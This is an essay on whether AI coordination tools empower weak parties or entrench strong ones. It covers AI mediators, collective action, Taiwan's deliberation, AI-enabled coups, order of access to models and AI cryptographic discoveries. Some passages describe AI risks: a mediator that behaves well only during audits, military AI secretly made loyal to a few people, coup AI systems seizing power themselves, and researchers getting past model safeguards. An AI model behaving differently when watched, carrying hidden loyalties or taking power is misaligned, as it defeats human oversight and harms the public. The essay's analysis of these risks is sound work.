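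Such tests could miss a mediator that behaves well only during audits, or one whose owner intervenes only when a lot of money is at stake. So auditors also need records of real cases, which contain the parties' secrets. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes letting participants see and correct the system's predictions of their preferences. That would expose some errors as they happen, but in a commercial negotiation each party could see only the predictions about itself.

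The parties could also choose the model together. In some American arbitrations, each side strikes names from a list of arbitrators. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied disputes between investors and brokerage firms that used such a system. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were more likely to be selected, because the firms knew the arbitrators' records better than their customers did. Choosing an AI mediator together would have the same flaw if a large company had used every model on the list hundreds of times and a skipper had used none. Publishing audit results for each model would reduce that advantage. Paying the mediator the same fee whether or not the parties sign would remove one reason for bias.

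## Whether the many gain more from cheap coordination than the few

A large company learns which mediators favour it by using them often. Skippers could learn this by pooling their records, but there are so many of them that organising it takes more effort than any one skipper will put in. AI could collect and compare the records with little effort. If the work of organising is what holds weak parties back, easier coordination should help them more than the strong, who never found organising hard. Anyone who fears that AI tools will serve domination has to answer this objection.

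### Olson's problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes often beat large groups whose members each have a little to lose. Some benefits, such as a lower tax, reach every member of a group whether or not they helped to win it, so each member is tempted to free-ride, leaving the work to the others. Olson argued that this gets worse as a group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks and a few members are less likely to gain enough to justify securing the benefit on their own. A larger group also has more people to find, persuade and keep together.

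Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is too pessimistic. In experiments where people can keep money or put it into a shared pot, they usually contribute about half of it at first, then less in later rounds as they see others holding back.

### Three firms and ten thousand customers

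Suppose three firms want officials to drop a price rule. Without the rule, they could charge each of their ten thousand customers $300 more a year, and each firm would gain $1 million a year. Lobbying costs $60,000, so any one of the firms would be willing to pay for it alone. AI might cut that cost to $6,000, but the firms would have lobbied anyway.

The customers would lose $3 million in total. Suppose their campaign to keep the rule is certain to succeed if everyone pays an equal share, and each missing share lowers the chance of success by 1 in 10,000.

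| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and informing customers | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Drafting the legal and political case | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Monitoring the officials and the firms | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Each customer's share of the total | $80 | $2 |
| What paying that share gains the customer | 3 cents | 3 cents |

As a group, the customers should campaign in either case, since even $80 each is much less than the $300 each would gain from success. But one person's contribution raises the chance of success by only 1 in 10,000, which is worth 3 cents to that person. A purely selfish customer would not pay $2 for that, let alone $80, so AI's 97.5% cut in the cost does not reduce free-riding.

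Selfish customers would pay nothing until the whole campaign cost less than $300, at which point any one of them would pay for all of it. Some useful steps may already cost less than that. For example, one person using an AI system can write a detailed complaint to a regulator in an evening.

Customers also differ in size. A hotel chain that buys a hundred times as much as the others would lose $30,000, so it would pay for the $20,000 campaign alone but not the $800,000 one. Real people are also less selfish than those in the example, and many will give $2 to a cause they believe in, though few will give $80. Free-riding therefore weakens the objection less than the bottom row of the table suggests.

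Free-riding disappears when a group can keep the benefit for its members. If an AI agent signs up 4,000 customers and offers their business to whichever firm gives the best price, only those who join get the discount. AI can probably help large numbers of people most through buyers' groups like this.

Fear of retaliation is harder to remove. Customers may worry that a firm will drop whoever complains first. Software could keep their pledges secret until 4,000 people have signed, so that nobody has to complain alone. But customers would have to trust whoever holds the list, and each would still prefer that 4,000 others sign instead.

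None of this gives the customers new leverage. If they need the product and all three firms act alike, a boycott hurts the customers more than the firms. The firms can also answer a $20,000 campaign with a larger one, since each has $1 million at stake.

The many do have one advantage that Olson pointed out, which is that their campaigns can succeed with many free-riders. A customer who stays out of a campaign takes nothing from the people in it, whereas a cartel needs almost every firm to join because any firm that stays out can take the members' business.

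### AI and free-riding

AI might even make free-riding worse. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that others in their group might. That knowledge alone made them contribute less to a shared pot and put in less effort in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever put in the least. They felt more distant from the possible AI users and expected less of them. About as many people as before were willing to match what others gave, so lower expectations seem to explain the drop more than a loss of goodwill does.

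In the 2026 study *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users could switch between selfish and public-spirited AI agents, and larger groups were more likely to drift towards the selfish ones. In groups of four, public-spirited agents persisted in two of the three games, probably because groups made up entirely of them did so well that other users copied them. But the agents could not talk to one another, which is most of what a coordination tool would let them do.

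### Workers

Unions have long dealt with free-riding by tying benefits to membership, or by getting employers to agree that everyone in a workplace must pay. There is little evidence yet that AI makes such organising easier. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI to Level Up Organizing* mentions campaigners who used AI-enhanced tools and TikTok against companies accused of union-busting, but does not report whether the tools helped. Employees may also be slower than executives to adopt AI tools. Labor Notes cites a six-country survey in which 87% of executives used them, compared with 27% of employees.

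Workers have won some limits on AI, including an agreement that requires management to negotiate before introducing new AI tools. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), these protections are spreading fastest in industries with a long history of unions, such as manufacturing, journalism and entertainment. This fits the view that workers' existing organisation and power to strike matter more than their software.

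Giving every worker an AI negotiator would not replace a union. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. The laid-off workers spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. Most of that loss falls on other firms, so a firm's own workers can't bargain it away. Each of those other firms loses too little from any one rival's layoffs to negotiate about them, and can't see how much that rival has automated. Better monitoring might reveal that, but each firm would still want the others to hold back first.

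Some weak groups also face a legal obstacle that coordination software can't remove. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that journalists, academics and other people whose work trains AI models bargain jointly with AI companies, and that regulators state publicly that such bargaining is legal. Without that assurance, these groups may be afraid to bargain jointly, because competition law can treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel.

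### Taiwan's experiments

Taiwan has tried harder than almost anywhere else to let large numbers of people deliberate online. After mass protests in 2014, the government asked civic programmers to build a way to consult the public, and the result was vTaiwan. It uses Polis, software that shows people short statements to agree or disagree with, sorts them into groups with similar opinions, and finds statements that appeal across the groups. One early subject was how to regulate Uber. Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* reports that more than 200,000 people have taken part. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that volunteers now also use AI to save time on analysis and reports.

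vTaiwan contributed to 26 national laws, but Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, relays the verdict of Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Officials had to take part in consultations but did not have to adopt the results. Madrid's platform did worse. Residents submitted 28,000 proposals, and one became policy.

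A later assembly seems to have achieved more. In March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should handle AI-generated falsehoods. Software managed speaking time and encouraged quiet members. Such an assembly largely avoids Olson's problem because a few hundred people do the work for everyone, and each member's voice counts for much more than a vote among millions.

Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85% of the participants in Taiwan's citizens' assembly were happy with the resulting measures, that the measures became law two months later, and that deepfake investment scams had fallen by more than 94% by 2025 (Tang attributes the last figure to official sources). However, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, records disagreement over whether platforms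 should regulate themselves, and connects the results to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed. The legislature passed the new laws in July, almost four months after the assembly. Taipei Times (2024) attributed the speed to wide agreement at a time when people were angry about fraud. The assembly may have shaped the law, but given the public mood, the legislature might have passed something similar without it.

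Internal documents obtained by Reuters show that Meta, Facebook's owner, expected identity checks on all advertisers to reduce scams but also to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company introduced the checks only where the law forced it to, as in Taiwan. In Japan, Meta made scam adverts harder for regulators to find, and the government then decided against stricter rules, according to Techzine's *Meta didn't do all it could to fend off scam ads*. The victims were many and scattered, while a single company with billions at stake could influence how large the problem looked.

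### Coalitions of small states

Some Pacific countries used to send two or three negotiators to climate talks while larger countries sent more than 200, according to IMUNA's *SPECPOL 2026 Update Brief*, a guide for student debaters. AI can make up part of that gap. For the COP30 summit in November 2025, German ministries built NegotiateCOP, which searches thousands of official submissions, compares countries' positions and identifies their "red lines" (BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*). That July, negotiators from nine African countries had used AI to find shared priorities (the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 2025). Neither account includes evidence that the tools changed what any delegation gained. NegotiateCOP is free, so large delegations can use it too, though they need it less.

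Small island states had already secured the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement without such tools. They had an alliance, a strong moral case and a rule that decisions require consensus. Fiji's chief negotiator wrote in Islands Business' *Defending ambition in Belém* that an entrenched divide between rich and poor countries still held back talks at COP30. A two-person team can't make a rich country pay, even if it has read every document.

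Trade talks show how strong states can get around a coalition. In 2003, about twenty developing countries led by Brazil and India opposed an American and European plan for farm trade, and the World Trade Organization's meeting in Cancún ended without a deal. The United States then put more effort into agreements with individual countries and small groups, where that coalition had no veto.

### Censoring the call to gather

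A government can also make organising difficult again for its opponents alone. In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They had downloaded the posts before censors could delete them. The censors targeted posts about events that might lead people to gather in the streets, including posts that supported the government. Posts that attacked the government were no more likely to be deleted than posts that praised it.

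Controls in China have tightened since then, but the logic still applies. Rulers can learn from scattered complaints where officials are failing, and each complainer stays alone. The threat to rulers comes when people discover that thousands of others would act with them. Language models could make this selective censorship easier by recognising a call to gather even when it is written in code words, while the rulers' own messages go through untouched. A background networking tool that introduces people with the same grievance would also give the police a list of them, if the police could read its records.

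### Needed less

Even if the many organise, the few may no longer need their cooperation. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army refused to fight them. But workers began a general strike, officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money, and after four days he gave up.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate defeats coups. Someone might train military AI systems to obey one leader instead of the law, or secretly make them loyal to a few people at an AI company. If AI systems had run Berlin's trains, ministries and power stations for Wolfgang Kapp in 1920, the general strike against his coup would have achieved much less.

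*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extends the argument to ordinary politics. Governments want healthy, contented citizens partly because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would lose that reason. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar called labour "a nonseizable, valuable good", since rulers can lock workers up but can't take their skills. Automation would remove the demand for those skills.

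We can compare the two effects by multiplying the chance that people act together by the harm their refusal would do to the ruler. Suppose AI tools raise that chance from 20% to 60%, while automation reduces the harm from a general strike from 100 units to 25. The expected pressure on the ruler falls from 20 to 15, even though the strikers are three times as likely to organise successfully. If automation reduced the harm only to 50, the pressure would rise to 30.

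### Replies to Hadshar

Hadshar thinks the strongest reply is that almost everyone, including most of those who are powerful now, would lose if a handful of people took control, so they should join forces to prevent it. She answers that they may notice too late, be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or accept a share of the new wealth. These are all coordination failures that good tools might prevent, so the reply is stronger than she allows, at least while people still have something to bargain with.

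She also concedes that power might stay spread out by default if AI improves less than she expects, competition puts equally good systems in many hands, or governments tax and redistribute the gains. But access to good models would not make everyone equal. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and their owners could run far more agents than a tenants' union could.

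Another reply is that plotters would have to trust their AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who hands a coup to AI systems, with few people left to control them, makes it easy for those systems to take power themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous. Others reply that Hadshar leaves out the most direct remedy, a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe.

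An overview on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, suggests keeping people "load-bearing" in important institutions. For example, a major military order could require approval from several people, and AI systems could follow the law rather than whoever operates them. The overview also points out that coups are contests of coordination. Plotters with few troops can win if each unit believes the others will not resist, so a secure way for loyal officers to find out what their colleagues will do could defeat a coup, as long as there are officers whose refusal would stop it.

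Both sides can accept that AI makes organising easier and that large groups will gain a good deal from this. They disagree about whether the strong will still need anything that the many can withhold. Before they had any AI, Taiwan's voters had votes, the island states had a veto and the unions had the power to strike. Automation most directly threatens the power to strike. Votes may remain effective for longer, but they also depend on people, namely the officials and soldiers who carry out the result.

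## Whether the order of access decides the outcome

Weaker parties can withhold votes, vetoes and labour, but a strong party that gets AI tools first may settle the terms before anyone else is ready to bargain. The paper that sketches the six tools predicts that some actors will get them earlier than others. Early access would matter little if the others could catch up and renegotiate.

The sequence claim is that sometimes they can't. The same actors can end up with the same tools and still live under different rules, because they got the tools in a different order. This differs from the complaint that the rich will always have better AI, since it could be true even if access became perfectly equal in the end. It rests on three premises:

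1. Using a tool before others have it brings an advantage.
2. The early user can turn that advantage into lasting terms before the others catch up.
3. Getting the tool later doesn't let the others undo those terms.

### A model of a head start

Suppose two fishing companies split a market 50–50. The first gets an AI negotiator that the second lacks, and gains 5 percentage points of market share each period as contracts come up for renewal. Once the second company has the same tool, it wins back 5 points per period until the split is even again. But if the first company's share reaches 70%, the terms become permanent, perhaps because it then has enough votes in the harbour association to write the rules.

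If the first company's lead lasts three periods, it has 65 at the end of the lead but is back at 50 three periods later. If the lead lasts four periods, it has 70 and stays there. A regulator can therefore prevent a lasting advantage by cutting the lead from four periods to three, but not by cutting it from ten to five.

Short leads can also add up. Suppose a better negotiator comes out every four periods, and the first company always has sole access to it for the first three. Its share rises to 65, slips to 60 in the fourth period, then climbs to 65 and 70 after the next version arrives. If new versions came only every six periods, the second company would have time to recover fully after each lead, and the first company could never lock in an advantage through three-period leads.

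The gain may not stay at 5. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a firm with better agents attracts more users, whose data then improve the agents further. But they also think extra ability may bring diminishing returns on many tasks, so that a cheap agent becomes good enough. 80,000 Hours considers a more extreme loop, in which the first developer to automate AI research pulls far ahead, but adds that this loop might fade, and others could then catch up.

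(All these numbers are only for illustration. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI negotiator wins market share, and real terms rarely become permanent at one sharp point.)

### Tools that need a partner

The model describes a one-sided tool, which benefits its holder immediately. In Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings, people with the stronger AI model got better prices within a single round of trading, which suggests how quickly such an advantage can take effect.

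A two-sided tool doesn't benefit its owner until someone else agrees to use it. If the first company owns the only AI mediator on the coast, its share stays at 50 until it finds a partner, and it has to offer that partner something. The owner therefore has a reason to share the tool early, which seems to make the order of access less important.

But the owner can choose whom to admit first and on what terms, and set the rules while few users can object. By the time a rival mediator appears, the owner's users may have named its service in all their contracts. A two-sided tool may therefore take longer to give its owner an advantage, but that advantage may be harder to undo.

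### Four sequences

The order matters more when the parties start unequal. Suppose the leader begins with a share of 60 and the weaker company with 40, each head start lasts three periods, and shares gradually return to 60–40 once both have the tool.

| Who gets the tool first | What happens | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | It reaches 70 after two periods | 70–30, permanently |
| Both together | Neither gains on the other | 60–40 |
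| A public institution, then the leader | The institution makes all terms below 80 open to challenge; the leader reaches 75 and falls back | 60–40 |
| The weaker company | It reaches 55 and falls back | 60–40 |

Only one of the four sequences changes the final split. Giving both companies the tool together preserves the inequality they started with. The weaker company would need six periods alone with the tool to secure a lasting lead, three times as long as the leader needs. A head start still brings the weaker company 45 extra points in total over five periods, which it could spend on something durable, such as its own quay.

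Weaker parties seldom get access first, because developers sell to whoever can pay. Even the free tool that German ministries built for small climate delegations was open to large ones.

Giving public institutions access first works only if they serve both sides. A regulator might use the tools to find unfair contracts before they spread, but an official might instead use them to help a favoured company. Even a public institution that citizens regard as their own is still the leader's government to people in other countries.

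### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Few leads have looked as decisive, so if the order of access generally decided the outcome, the United States should have imposed lasting terms on the Soviet Union in those four years.

The American nuclear monopoly produced very few Soviet concessions. While it lasted, Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Soviet leaders also had good reason to doubt that Washington would start a nuclear war over the government of Poland, and their army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but it is hard to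 know whether Stalin ever planned one.

In the model's terms, the lead was long but the gain per period was close to zero. The United States helped build lasting institutions in these years, including NATO, but it owed much of that influence to its economy. Governments had agreed on the new monetary system in 1944, before anyone had an atomic bomb.

The United States also offered to give up its atomic monopoly, but the talks failed over which steps would come first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the controls were working.

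Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm with no way to check that other states had complied. Destroying the weapons could not have erased the American head start, because only the Americans and their wartime partners would have known from experience how to build a bomb. Ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American approach that December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

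Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme, so perhaps no schedule would have satisfied him. But the failure shows why a leader's offer to share later may not reassure the others, who must rely on the leader's word while they are weakest.

The Americans also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. It took four, partly because spies had passed it the American design. A group that overestimates its lead may be slow to use it, while one that expects to be overtaken soon may take more risks.

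The order of nuclear access did have a lasting effect later, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that exploded a device before the start of 1967. China qualified because it first exploded one in 1964, although other countries had done so earlier. India first exploded one in 1974 and was excluded from that status.

### Telegraph cables

Britain's lead in undersea telegraph cables fits much better with the claim that the order of access decides the outcome. After engineers completed the first lasting Atlantic cable in 1866, British companies laid lines to India, East Asia, Australia and South America. By 1892 they owned about two-thirds of the world's cables, and in 1896 they owned 24 of the 30 cable-laying ships. Britain also dominated the trade in gutta-percha, the tree latex that insulated the wires.

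A cable needs a government's permission to come ashore and customers at both ends. Other countries gave permission because they wanted the connection, and many kept using British lines because those lines already reached almost everywhere.

When Britain went to war with the Boer republics in 1899, its censors began to control messages to southern Africa, including those of other countries. France and Germany saw the danger and laid more cables of their own, and by 1904 Germany had two across the Atlantic. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel.

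Germany then had to send some messages through other countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line to send a secret offer of alliance to Mexico. The line passed through Britain, where codebreakers read the message. The offer's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

As the third premise predicts, late access therefore didn't undo Britain's advantage. But Germany lost its cables because Britain had the stronger navy, and they would have been just as exposed if a German company had laid the first cable in 1866. Britain's early start does explain why so many countries depended on its lines. Britain still had about 43% of the world's cables in 1923. Short-wave radio hurt the British companies more than rival cables had, taking so much of their business in the late 1920s that they merged with the Marconi company.

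The bomb gave its owner an immediate advantage but few lasting terms over others, while the cables took decades to build and remained influential for half a century. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an AI registry or arbitration service that everyone joins willingly could matter more in the long run than a highly skilled AI negotiator that rivals soon copy.

### Who gets AI first now

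AI developers use new models first, before releasing them, and chosen partners usually get access next. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

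Even large governments can wait a long time for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos only at the start of June, almost two months after the launch.

The US government has sought early access to some AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a voluntary framework covering models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before their trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial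 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The model of a head start helps explain why people would argue about such numbers. Take a period to be 30 days and assume that a new model arrives every 120 days. A 30-day lead brings the early holder 5 points, which it loses again in the next period. A 90-day lead would reach the permanent threshold in the second round, after 180 days. (The government isn't competing for a share of a fish market, and the order doesn't let it use the models however it likes. But it does negotiate with foreign governments and companies that lack them.)

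In practice the government has also influenced who gets access next. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). CNBC's sources said in July that the White House was deciding which companies got the newest models, although an official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from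 sharing them with other governments.

The public can also get open-weight models, the best of which are some months behind the best closed ones. The framework leaves these out, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Open-weight models limit how long any closed model can stay far ahead of what everyone else has, unless nobody outside the laboratory knows about the lead.

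### The code-breaking discoveries

The public learned of one such lead on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

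| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them |
| The US government | The weaknesses, from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was real, through classified channels |
| Some technology companies | An unknown amount, in private briefings |
| Everyone else | That weaknesses exist, but not in which algorithms |

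A method for breaking codes is a very one-sided tool, because its victims don't consent and may never find out. It would also undermine other coordination tools, since confidential mediators and auditors depend on encryption. Someone who could break that encryption might read the worst terms each side would accept. Nothing published shows that anyone has used these discoveries this way. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

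Defenders can respond by switching to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, brought their own switch forward by years, to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up too. Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch. An organisation that follows the British timetable could therefore stay exposed more than three years longer than the companies that discovered the weaknesses.

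Switching encryption standards late also leaves earlier messages unprotected. A spy agency that recorded encrypted messages in 2026 can keep them and decrypt them once it has a practical attack, even if the sender has since changed standards. This is the clearest example of the third premise, because gaining access later cannot make those messages secret again.

There is a good case for telling a government first, because publishing the method would give it to every hostile intelligence service before anyone had switched. The companies also make some of this work public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not endanger systems in use.

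The NSA both protects American codes and breaks other people's. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that only people with access to classified information can know whether the agency had already found the weaknesses. If it had, the order of discovery differed from the one in the table. Soghoian argues that NIST, the civilian standards body, should speak for the government and that cryptographers should get briefings they can discuss in public.

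The NSA may want to make its early access routine. Reuters' sources, cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said it is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking findings by AI companies. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed these accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees what in this field.

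Restrictions could also shorten the American lead. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead in this field.

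America's allies have different worries. UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes European experts' fear of depending on American intelligence. Britain has a close intelligence partnership with Washington, but a country without one has to choose new encryption without knowing what was wrong with its old encryption.

### Staged and equal access

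Staged access is the most common proposal for controlling who gets a powerful model first. Developers give the model to defenders, such as banks and the maintainers of widely used software, who use it to find and fix security flaws before criminals get access to it. Glasswing, Daybreak and the 30-day framework all follow this idea to some extent.

Giving defenders early access works when they can use the head start to repair something, as when a software company patches a flaw in a month. Tenants have no similar fix against a landlord with a better negotiator, so releasing bargaining agents to landlords first would only add to the landlords' advantage. It makes more sense to release such tools to both sides on the same day, or to the weaker side first.

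Releasing AI agents to everyone at the same time wouldn't lead to equal use, since large firms can afford more agents and the staff to run them. Sharp and colleagues therefore suggest studying public investment in the infrastructure that agents need, as well as common standards that let different agents work together. They also imagine "public-good" agents that would fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them.

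The main objection to wide release is that it also helps criminals and colluders. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer loses control of every copy (Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026)). A confidential auditor that anyone can download would help a cartel of ten small concrete firms just as much as a cartel of three large ones.

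This objection is strong for code-breaking and hacking, where one attacker can harm millions. It is weaker for private negotiation advice, which criminals can use to do only limited damage and which helps many people who now have no adviser. Confidential auditors fall in between. Keeping them from the public wouldn't stop large firms from colluding, since those firms could build or buy their own, but it would prevent many small cartels that competition authorities would otherwise have to deal with.

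A single general-purpose model can do all these jobs, so it is hard to schedule access to each one separately. OpenAI's plan to release Astra broadly but restrict its hacking abilities is one way to do this. It works only as long as the restrictions hold, and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models began with researchers getting past such safeguards.

Staged access would also be less dangerous if early holders accepted limits on how they used the model. A government could be allowed to spend its 30 days testing the model and repairing its own systems, but not preparing for trade talks, and an outside auditor could check its logs. The government would then gain less from each period of early access, even if its lead were just as long. Published descriptions of the American framework mention no such limit, but the text is still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains one.

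### What matters more than order

The model makes it possible to compare the order of access with other causes. Each row changes one thing about the original 50–50 example.

| Change | Periods alone needed for permanent terms |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The tool is twice as effective | 2 |
| The holder starts with 60 | 2 |
| The holder starts with 40 | 6 |
| Customers have good alternatives, which cuts the gain to 2 points | 10 |
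| Courts will reopen any terms below a share of 90 | 8 |
| No terms can become permanent | No lead is long enough |

Law probably matters most, because it can decide whether an early advantage becomes permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave lasting status as nuclear-weapon states only to those that had tested a weapon before 1967. A right to reopen contracts would instead let disadvantaged parties renegotiate later. Law is much weaker between states, because the strongest party often can't be made to obey it.

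The next factor is existing power, which determines what each side starts with and what it can do if talks fail. It also often determines who gets access first. The US government saw the cryptographic findings early because the companies that made them are American. If automation also makes the leader less dependent on everyone else, latecomers will have little to bargain with when they get the tools, and the lead will fade more slowly.

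Ownership matters more than the length of a single lead, because an owner can renew its lead by holding back the next version. Britain's cable companies kept their lead partly by owning the ships that laid the cables. The length of a lead is decisive only when the early holder is close to locking in its terms. The American nuclear monopoly shows that four years can be too short if the tool doesn't produce concessions. Being first matters least, since it has little effect without at least one of the other causes.

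The order of access is, however, the easiest of these causes to change. A few companies and officials choose release dates and can change them in a week, while a new law or a rival network may take years. But they would be choosing without knowing how close anyone is to the threshold. A right to renegotiate would work even without that knowledge. If anyone who signed a long contract without an AI agent comparable to the other side's could reopen it a year later, a landlord who got a better agent first would have much less to gain from rushing tenants into ten-year leases.
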